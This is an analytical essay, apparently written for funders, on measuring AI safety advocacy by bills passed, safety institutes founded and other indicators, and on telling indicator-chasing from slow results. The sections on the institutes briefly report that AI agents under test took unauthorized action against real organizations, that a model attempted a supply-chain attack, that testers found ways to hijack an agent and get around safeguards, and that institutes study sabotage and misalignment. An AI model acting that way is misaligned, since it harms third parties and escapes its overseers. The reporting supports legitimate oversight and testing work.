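| A member introduces it | One lawmaker is willing to put their name to it | Whether anyone else will consider it |
| A committee or chamber passes it | A majority accepts the current wording | Which provisions will survive |
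| A governor or president signs it | Developers have a legal duty | Whether that duty lowers risk |
| An agency prepares to apply it | Officials have staff and procedures | Whether they can recognize a violation |
| The agency enforces it | A developer has paid a fine or changed something | Whether the change made a catastrophe less likely |

The first four stages are mostly evidence about politicians. Developers may start complying once a law is signed, but outsiders usually learn little about compliance until an agency begins checking.

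### Why introducing a bill is cheap

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill without anyone else's support. In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew gave an influential explanation of why members bother with bills that are unlikely to pass. He argued that members who want to be re-elected advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits, and engage in "position taking", which means publicly stating views that their supporters like. A position can win votes even if nothing comes of it. Introducing a bill on AI puts a member's view on record and takes some staff time, though less if an advocacy group supplies the text.

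Voters don't seem to put much pressure on members to get their bills passed. *Credit Claiming* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that survey respondents did not distinguish between messages that took a position and messages that described results. It also found only a weak relationship between how often members claim credit and how effective they are. A later paper from the center, *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), found by contrast that members who claim more credit are more effective. But it also found that few people notice these claims, so a member whose bills don't advance probably has little to fear from voters.

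Most bills don't become law. In the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law). That total combines the Congressional Record's tables for the two sessions, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The numbering in the National Archives' *118th Congress* shows that 274 became law, or about 1.7%. The Congressional Record tables show that 962 passed the chamber where they started, and the 274 laws equal about 28% of that number. Passing one chamber is therefore a far more informative milestone than introduction.

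One member can also distort the total. Volden and Wiseman (2025) report in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* that Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills on a single day in March 2023. None progressed further, but they make up about 3% of everything introduced in that two-year Congress. When scoring how much members achieve, Volden and Wiseman counted all 521 as one bill.

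### How many AI laws Congress has passed

The 1.7% figure underestimates how often proposals succeed, because Congress often puts the text of one bill inside another. Representative Don Bacon sponsored 59 bills in the 118th Congress, and none became law on its own. But other laws included substantial parts of 11 of them, so Volden and Wiseman rank him second among House Republicans.

The number of AI bills in the 118th Congress depends on what counts as an AI bill. The law firm Mintz (2023) found over 100 that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first nine months, but its tracker kept only those that were mainly about regulating AI or would set up significant AI programs. Some related proposals became law as part of larger acts, including Senator Gary Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act, which was about tracing where digital content comes from. The common claim that this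 Congress's AI bills failed may still be roughly right for stand-alone bills.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* gives a much larger number, 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The count comes from AGORA, the observatory's database of AI laws and policies. Most of the 147 come from the annual defence acts, and AGORA can list individual sections of an act as separate entries. One entry is a section of the 2021 defence act that allows grants for teaching high-school military cadets any of a dozen named subjects, including artificial intelligence and health sciences.

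Most of the 147 laws fund AI-related work, commission studies or bring people together, and ETO found that very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Some may still be useful, such as one that set up an AI security center at the National Security Agency. An advocate could defend saying either that Congress has passed almost no AI laws or that it has passed 147, but a funder couldn't learn from either figure whether any developer now has to test a dangerous model.

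Counting bills across states can also mislead because many of the bills are related. The ACLU (2026), working with researchers at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to April 2025 and found that legislators often borrowed language from one another's bills. If 20 states consider nearly the same text, the count rises by 20, although they are all considering one idea.

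### What legislators traded for passage

California's SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to regulate the most advanced models directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which SB 1047 also inspired, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. Judged by whether they became law, the three bills count as one failure and two successes.

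| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model itself | Developer must be able to shut it down fully before training begins | None | No deployment if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
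| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated state body | A new board | None | None | A new office in the financial regulator |

Most of the details on SB 1047, SB 53 and the first version of RAISE come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, a first violation could have led to a $50 million penalty for the developer under SB 1047, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

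The legislature also weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual independent audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Legislators had removed the audits by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this removal among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

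In a process called dilution, legislators give up provisions one at a time in exchange for votes, a signature or quieter opposition. Each trade may be sensible, and a bill that nobody will compromise on usually dies. But a campaign that wants to report passing a law has a reason to accept every trade, because a law that has lost its audit requirement still counts as one law.

One of these trades will affect an official statistic. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The September amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer that loses control of a model must report it under that category only if someone dies or is injured. The intrusions into outside systems that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify, since nobody reported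 injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal them. A count of zero could therefore mean that the law works, that developers were lucky, or that the definition excluded the incidents that occurred.

Enforcement could be weak for other reasons. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 53 has no dedicated regulator and spreads its functions across several bodies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the emergency services office and the attorney general will need specialist expertise to evaluate incidents. In *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Transformer expected that enforcement without audits would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

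Some of the amendments to RAISE were concessions to developers, but at least one made the law broader. The first version covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities and in which the developer was a "substantial factor". The amended version drops both tests, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Scoring the amendments only by the size of the fines would miss this change.

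### Whether the weaker law was worth having

SB 53 is clearly weaker than SB 1047, but that doesn't make it a loss. The governor had already vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. The absence of audits from SB 53 is more likely to have been an avoidable loss. A lack of votes was probably not the obstacle, because the state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0 and the Assembly committee had approved the bill 10 to 0. Nobody outside the governor's office can know whether including the audits would have led to another veto.

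The harder question is what a weak law does to the chances of a strong one. Suppose a strong law would reduce risk by 5 units and a weak one by 1. If advocates turn down the weak law, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing later, so refusing has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If they accept the weak law, they gain 1 for certain, and a strong law would later add another 4 with probability p. Accepting is better when

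1 + 4p > 1.5,

which means when p is above 12.5%. The weak law would have to cut the strong law's chances by more than half before accepting it was a mistake. But if the weak law is worth only 0.2, p has to be above about 27%, and even a slight obstruction makes it a bad bargain. (The example leaves out timing, which favours the weak law if the dangerous years come soon.)

There is some evidence that California's SB 53 was a useful first step. Transformer suggests that the safety policies the law requires companies to publish could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which would strengthen later lawsuits. New York's amended law resembles SB 53 in many ways but has a shorter reporting deadline and creates a new office, so New York legislators treated SB 53 partly as something to improve on.

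New York also provides the best evidence that SB 53 impeded stronger legislation. The original RAISE Act would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and its fines were ten times as high as those in the final version. Once California had passed a milder law, Governor Hochul could cite it as a respectable precedent for softening RAISE. She might have weakened the bill anyway, since the same industry had pressured governors in both states.

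A federal law could adopt a weak standard and stop states from exceeding it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against adopting California's rules nationally, partly because they require no independent verification. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. States could not have required developers to test models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026), though the ban would have expired after three years (ArcaMax). Congress could have proposed such a ban even if SB 53 had never existed, so the draft is weak evidence against accepting SB 53. SB 53 looks more like a first step toward stronger laws than an obstacle to them, but the success or failure of a stronger state bill in 2027 would be much better evidence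 than anything so far.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small group founded in 2023, lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI. Its main product was a model bill, first published in April 2024, that would require private audits of advanced AI models and create a government office that could block a model's deployment if its audit was inadequate. A year later, the Center revised the bill to rely more on private auditors, hoping to attract Republicans.

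In a 2025 funding appeal, executive director Jason Green-Lowe described the group's record and warned that the Center would have to close within 30 days without the money. The appeal separates outputs from outcomes more clearly than most such documents. The outputs included 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 press appearances, from a staff that averaged about six. The outcomes included three offices accepting the Center's edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power.

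None of those three bills passed. Green-Lowe said this was because almost nothing passed in the 118th Congress. A critic replied that many bills had passed inside spending bills and other packages, but agreed that the session was unusually slow. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) supports both of them. Congresses since 1989 had passed more than 380 bills on average, but one stopgap spending bill at the end of 2024 ran to nearly 1,550 pages and included plenty of unrelated legislation. The slow session is a weaker explanation than it seems, however, because even if 380 of the 16,554 bills had become law, the rate would have been only 2.3%, and most bills that the Center edited would still have failed.

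Outsiders can't check whether parts of the three bills survived elsewhere, because the Center for AI Policy kept the offices' names secret, as Washington custom requires. This makes the claim weak evidence for a funder, but it also shows a drawback of relying on countable influence. The Center told lawmakers they could split up its model bill or adapt it without giving the group credit. An advocate who works this way may achieve more than one who insists on public credit, but have fewer results to list in an annual report.

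The same critic caught a more basic error. Green-Lowe had praised the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act and said it would require federally funded laboratories to confirm the identity of customers who bought synthetic DNA. The critic pointed out that the bill only empowered the federal standards agency to develop standards and best practices for screening. Green-Lowe agreed, explained that the requirement was in a 2023 executive order, and promised a correction. It was an honest mistake, and Green-Lowe corrected it quickly. The Center was the only organization listed as endorsing the bill, and a tally of endorsements would have been the same whether the bill imposed a requirement or only provided for guidance.

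Green-Lowe also argued that AI safety funders favour research too heavily, estimating that the field has about three researchers for every advocate working on US AI governance. On this view, companies' incentives to release unsafe products are already well understood and changing them takes political effort, but many good proposals sit in papers that nobody brings to lawmakers. Papers are easy to count, and a funder can be sure of getting one, so a preference for them could itself be a case of following an indicator. But a funder who doesn't yet know which rules would reduce risk should probably pay to find out before paying to promote them, and the 406 meetings aren't evidence that more meetings would have produced a law. Green-Lowe's argument is strongest for proposals that researchers have already examined carefully but nobody has drafted as bills.

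### What a failed bill can still achieve

A bill that never passes can put a subject on the agenda and teach the people who will handle later bills. Green-Lowe found that many congressional staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Drafting a bill also forces its authors to settle practical questions. While writing its own, the Center learned that the standards agency, part of the Commerce Department, didn't want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the department would need a new office.

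The text may also become useful after an accident, when lawmakers want to act quickly and have no time to work out the details. The Center hoped that officials it already knew would ask for its advice then. This is a reasonable theory of change, but until a crisis comes, it is hard to tell from a group's record whether its plan is good.

Comparing the wording of bills can help show whether a failed bill influenced later ones. If later lawmakers adopt its definitions or enforcement powers, that is evidence of influence that a count of introductions can't provide. The ACLU's computational analysis of borrowed language shows how to look for this on a large scale. Senator Mitt Romney's unsuccessful bill of December 2024, which the Center for AI Policy strongly endorsed, would have created an office in the Commerce Department, and so would all three of the main proposals before Congress two years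 later. The similarity may reflect the bill's influence, or Commerce may have been the obvious place for such an office.

### Three federal proposals in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes those three proposals. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ considerably in what they would require.

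| Proposal | What sets it apart | What could limit its effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Developers would have no federal standard to meet before the government stepped in |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | A company could still use a dangerous model internally, unless the approval rules cover that too |
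| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

A count of bills introduced would leave out the SAFE AI Act, because nobody has formally introduced it, although it would go furthest in regulating how companies work. Even if the president signed it in mid-2027, most of its measures would not start until around the end of 2028, and developers now release major new models every few months. A weaker law that took effect immediately could do more good in the meantime.

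The count will also rise soon, even without progress, as sponsors reintroduce bills that lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An organization that adds up introductions across years will count the same proposal twice. A more useful record would follow each provision, such as the approval requirement, and note whether the reintroduced bill keeps it, who has joined as a sponsor, and whether a committee schedules a vote.

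### Election wins

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. Transformer also thinks that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

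A campaign group can therefore have a good record without having changed many results. Suppose one group endorses 20 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning before it spent anything, and 18 of them win. Its success rate is 90%, but it could have expected 17 to win without its help. A second group endorses 10 candidates who each had a 40% chance beforehand, and six win. Its success rate is only 60%, but two more candidates won than expected. Luck alone could easily explain either result, since the number of wins would typically vary by about 1.6 in both cases, and by more if a national swing moved all the races together. Still, a funder who compared success rates would prefer the first group, and groups that wanted to impress that funder would learn to endorse candidates who were already likely to win.

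In a year when one party does very well, a group's record also depends heavily on which party it supported. Comparing each result with a forecast made before the group's campaign would remove some of this effect. So would comparing the candidates it supported with similar candidates in the same party that it didn't support.

A winning candidate still has to act on AI safety in office. The Center for AI Policy endorsed two congressional candidates who had promised to promote AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean, later wrote to the heads of AI companies asking how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments, in language that partly echoed the Center's questionnaire for candidates. The letter is better evidence than the election result, though writing one is also an easy way to take a position. In 2027, members who campaigned on AI safety may have to vote on whether to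 keep audits or release approvals in a bill when removing them would win more support. There will also be strong pressure to trade provisions for President Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

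## Counting AI safety institutes founded

A government can found an AI safety institute without the votes needed to pass a law. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK's institute in November 2023. According to Eastern Eye, many people doubted at the time that the country needed one. An institute is an attractive milestone because it has a name, a date and a minister to announce it. Campaigners who asked for one can report that they got it. By July 2026, the institutes' international network had ten members, including the European Union and Kenya.

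The number of members is a poor guide to how much testing anyone does, partly because a government can add one by relabelling an existing body. According to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 policy brief, Singapore built its institute out of a research centre from 2022. The European Commission gave the role to its AI Office, which it had designed mainly to apply the EU's AI Act. Relabelling doesn't make an institute weak. Singapore had already tested a leading model by attacking it, while the AI Office, which counts equally as a member, had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

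### What an announcement leaves open

Five features separate a working institute from a nominal one, and a minister can announce an institute before settling any of them:

- Staff: can it hire and keep people whom AI companies would also like to employ?
- Money: do the funds arrive every year, or do they exist only in a plan?
- Access: do companies let it test models before release, and with the safeguards switched off if necessary?
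- Legal power: can it delay a dangerous release, or get a body with that power to act?
- Continuity: does its mission survive a new minister or director?

The features depend on one another. An institute with money but no early access can only test models that the public is already using. With access but no power, it can find a fault and then has to hope that the company fixes it. (The internal safety teams that companies promised under the 2026 Accord face much the same questions.)

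In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organization's formal structure can differ from its daily work. Schools and hospitals need the approval of the people who fund and license them, so they adopt the departments, job titles and procedures those people expect. Following this structure strictly would often interfere with the work, so staff work in their own way and managers avoid inspecting them too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. One sign of it is that an organization settles for an aim that is easier to show it has met, such as treating patients rather than curing them, or turning out students whether or not they have learned much.

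The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a related failure among states, which they call isomorphic mimicry. A government copies the form of an institution that works elsewhere, and wins approval or aid for doing so, without gaining the original's abilities. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake may be safer because it looks like a venomous one.

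By the late 2000s, Uganda had anti-corruption laws that Global Integrity, a group that compares countries' laws with their practice, rated as close to perfect. Anyone who counted only the laws would have placed Uganda among the world's leaders, but Global Integrity also found a very wide gap between those laws and what officials did.

Under mimicry, the worry is that an AI safety institute does little substantive work, while under decoupling it may do plenty of work, possibly good work, that its name describes badly.

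### Three institutes compared

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its budget and staff numbers. Figures are harder to assemble for its American counterpart, which is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until September 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The EU figures below date from 2024.

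| | UK | US | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Six teams, none of them hiring at the end of September 2026 | Still without a head of AI safety months after its 2024 launch |
| Money | £66 million a year | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Access before release | Yes, if companies agree | Yes, if companies agree | No routine testing, but the AI Act lets it demand access for an evaluation |
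| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Continuity | One change of name; same technology chief since 2024 | Two changes of name; three people in charge during 2026 | Duties set by law |

A third of the American institute's $15 million budget was temporary. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the institute to grow, breaks the total down into a $10 million appropriation and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the institute would cost $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, before the spring's jump in AI hacking ability. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the institute's newest name, lists the six teams as not hiring.

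The leadership has also been unstable. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April 2026. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the head of NIST then became acting director, and a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

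"None" in the American column also needs a qualification, because other parts of the government can stop a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company complied by shutting off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The institute seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, but Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

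An executive order signed ten days earlier had not strengthened that connection. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, explain that the order invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, rules out compulsory licences, and leaves NIST with only a consultative role. They could not tell whether the arrangement would contribute to the institute's testing or run alongside it.

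Every column of the table has a weakness. The UK has people, money and access, but companies can ignore its findings. The EU has the legal power, but in 2024 it was slow to hire someone to lead the technical work. Bills that would let an American regulator block a model would fill one gap in the US column but would not fix the staffing problem.

### Whether the work changed with the names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *Global AI safety network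 latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that attributed the network's change to a "re-focus".

People worried about losing control of advanced AI might reasonably have seen these changes as a retreat. If they were right, work on preventing loss of control should have shrunk after the institutes changed their names.

Safety work at Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) appears to have grown since it was renamed the AI Security Institute. AISI's index of posts goes back to early 2024, and the earliest one labelled "Control", about limiting the damage that a misaligned AI agent could do, dates from two months after the renaming. Later posts cover whether models can copy themselves, whether an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 was misaligned, and whether models would sabotage safety research. By February 2026, a funding programme for alignment research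 had reached £27 million. The government said at the renaming that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so any narrowing of its work was probably in those areas.

The American case is more mixed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the first renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission, but the official description of that mission changed. A NIST presentation (2026) lists the institute's focus areas as AI adoption at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries, but does not include loss of control. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

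Yet the testing continued. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. This looks like a fairly helpful kind of decoupling. An administration that disliked the word "safety" got a name and a mission statement it could defend, while engineers kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

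Public reporting changed more. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of two leading American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June 2026 officials told the American institute to pause its public reports while it kept testing internally, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the research be published where possible.

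The pause was either partial or short. The institute later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and in July it released a joint report on another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Such reports are useful, but they fit the focus on competition with China and don't embarrass any American company. The institute's name didn't change that June, so a campaigner watching for renamings would have missed the month when officials restricted it most.

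The network's membership stayed at ten. Its new name describes its work rather well. In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep evaluations comparable. The Future Society had hoped for more in *Safer together* (2024), including a rapid joint response to AI incidents and mutual recognition of evaluations. AISI's account of the July meeting reports no progress on either. Members would need common methods before they could recognize each other's evaluations, so the guidance may be an early step towards that, but it is still far from a joint decision about a model.

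### Faults found and fixed

Published evaluations show that an institute has skilled people and access to models, but not that anyone acted on the results. The documents that companies publish with a new model, usually called system cards or model cards, are better evidence. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute, and none found by the American one.

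This is good evidence that the UK institute does real work. A company gains little by crediting a government tester with finding flaws in its product, and an institute that existed only on paper could not have found them.

The American institute's zero is harder to interpret because its agreements allow testing in classified settings, so it may report faults that could not appear in a public card. It has also found serious faults before. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards after the British and American testers found a general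 way around them.

These cases come closer to risk reduction than anything else in the institutes' record, because a product changed after a government body tested it, but they are still some distance from it. A hijacked browsing session is less serious than a catastrophe, and the companies' own testers or outside researchers might have found the same flaws a few weeks later. The institutes may well have made more difference to dangerous capabilities that outsiders cannot legally study, such as help with biological weapons, but they can publish least about this work.

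### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check an institute's budget and legal powers, but its access is harder to verify because it rests on private agreements. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the American institute's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not released it. Outsiders also cannot confirm the figure of more than 40 evaluations or learn how many led to a fix.

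The system cards have a different weakness. Companies write them and can leave out faults they didn't repair, and an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for its next round of access has a reason not to complain. A claim is more convincing when the institute and the company publish separate accounts that agree on what the tester found and what the company changed. Some secrecy is still legitimate, since a full description of a working attack would help attackers. A Canadian contribution to the network's discussions proposes that evaluators state their aims and methods openly and withhold only the sensitive details, which would let outsiders judge a test without being able to repeat the attack.

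AISI also disclosed that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under its supervision took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It described changes to its own security, and in October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. The incident counts against AISI's precautions, but a body that did no testing would have had no such incident, and this one is strong evidence that AISI runs demanding tests on very capable models.

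## Telling indicator-chasing from slow results, ordinary failure and reasonable bets

Accusing an organization of Goodharting means claiming that its indicator rose but the organization got no closer to its goal. Without a way to observe risk reduction, nobody can show this directly, and the accusation is just as hard to refute. If a campaign's signature count rises, a critic can say that the campaign is chasing signatures. If the campaign then produces a careful internal evaluation, the critic can dismiss it as another indicator. The criticism is useful to a funder only if the critic says what evidence would count against it.

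### What researchers found in emergency departments

Hospitals are an easier case because researchers can observe both waiting times and deaths. From 2009, New Zealand required its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) searched four hospitals' records for patterns that honest recording wouldn't produce. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have been recorded at exactly 360, the six-hour limit. After the target began, the share rose above a tenth at all four hospitals and reached 24% at one. Staff were evidently recording some patients as gone while they were still there. This and other kinds of gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements.

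England set a four-hour limit on emergency department waits, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found a very large spike in departures right at the limit. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards to meet it, which raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. But the policy cut the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, and their deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, probably because they got treatment sooner. The spike and the extra admissions were therefore not proof of Goodharting. Kelman and Friedman's earlier paper, *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested for the side effects people expected from the same target and found no evidence of any at England's 155 hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006.

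An accusation of gaming can fail when tested, and even clear signs of gaming don't prove that the goal suffered. Evaluators of AI safety groups can look for similar signs, but they have no measure like a death rate to check whether the goal suffered.

### Five other explanations

Suppose a policy group has worked for three years and the counts it tracks look good, but no government has adopted a rule the group wanted. The group may have been chasing its indicators, but at least five other explanations also fit, and we would expect different evidence under each one.

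| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Indicator-chasing | The count rises while the uncounted quality of the same work falls |
| Slow results | Quality holds up, and later steps begin roughly when the group said they would |
| A mistaken theory of change | The group does its part well, but the response it expected never comes, even where nobody opposes it |
| Incompetence | The count disappoints, and so does the work that nobody counts |
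| Outside opposition | Capable groups with different methods get stuck at the same step, and get further where their opponents are weaker |
| A bet on building capacity | The group said beforehand what the capacity was for, and uses it when the occasion comes |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a group with a mistaken theory of change may stick to it for years because the number it tracks keeps rising.

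Slow results are common in politics. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform failed in the early 1990s and won in 2010, after decades of work. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions used a similar strategy on a huge scale, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. An evaluator who visited both campaigns a few years earlier probably could not have told which would win.

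They also warn against relying on interim goals. A small reform can let politicians feel that they have dealt with a problem, and an early victory can alert the other side. A milestone can therefore mislead people even if nobody is chasing it. But any group can keep excusing its lack of results by saying that results take decades, unless it says in advance what should have happened by when.

AI policy groups also face real opposition from outside. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, lists governments' wish to accelerate AI among the obstacles that safety groups can't control. It cites figures showing that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. If opposition is holding a group back, other competent groups should be stuck at the same point.

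### The argument over *Feedback from where?*

Milan Griffes made a broad accusation of indicator-chasing in *Feedback from where?*, a post about organizations connected with effective altruism. According to Griffes:

- Giving What We Can focused on the number of pledges rather than the money its members gave.
- Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit money to charity, focused on sums pledged and donated rather than what they achieved.
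- The Against Malaria Foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell focused on nets distributed rather than changes in malaria.
- 80,000 Hours tracked advising calls and career changes rather than what its advisees went on to accomplish.

Griffes thought these organizations had plenty of feedback, but that too much of it was the opinions and decisions of other people in the same community.

Griffes didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. The post built on a comment by jimrandomh, who doubted that these organizations were worse at getting feedback than similar ones and knew that some of them had not consciously dismissed it. But jimrandomh saw some truth in the idea that they avoided feedback unintentionally, by forgetting discouraging information and rewarding good news. People considering a check on their work tend to imagine the shame of a bad result more vividly than the chance to switch to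 something better. In jimrandomh's experience this fear is mostly mistaken, because people usually welcome a change of course after poor results. Griffes agreed, having noticed the same avoidance in personal behaviour.

Indicator-chasing can start quickly. *The natural state is goodhart* describes a conversation in which a mentor snapped her fingers whenever the author said something helpful. The author immediately began trying to earn snaps instead of solving the problem. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that indicator-chasing can happen without money, an employer or dishonesty. It also shows why an accusation of unconscious avoidance is so hard to answer, because sincere people would deny it whether or not it was true.

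The organizations' replies were more specific than the accusation. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that the charity investigated the most valuable career changes. A third party had conducted the previous year's interviews so that interviewees would be less inclined to flatter the charity, and staff estimated the value of a random sample of other changes for comparison. The charity used the number of calls only as an early sign, after checking that calls seemed to predict valuable career changes. Evaluation had taken perhaps 5–10% of the team's time in recent years.

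Giving What We Can replied that it did report donations, but that day to day it mainly tracked the number of active members keeping their pledge. It wanted to build a culture of giving, and a single billionaire could distort the donation total in any year. Founders Pledge said that it reported money most prominently but also evaluated the charities that received it, with a full review roughly every two years. Its representative objected that Griffes had confused a headline figure with everything an organization uses to guide its decisions.

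The objection seems to defeat most of what Griffes wrote about 80,000 Hours. Griffes replied that the post was about what organizations focused on, not what they formally tracked, even though its sentence about 80,000 Hours used the word "tracking". This made the claim harder to refute but less useful, because people can't check what an organization focuses on until they agree on what would count as evidence of it.

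Griffes was more persuasive in asking Founders Pledge whether, if its recommendation sends $5 million to a charity, it later asks what the charity did with the money and publishes a judgement. Founders Pledge had pointed to its research on which charities to recommend, which is mostly a forecast. Griffes's question has a yes-or-no answer, and Griffes said that GiveWell basically does this kind of follow-up for its top charities.

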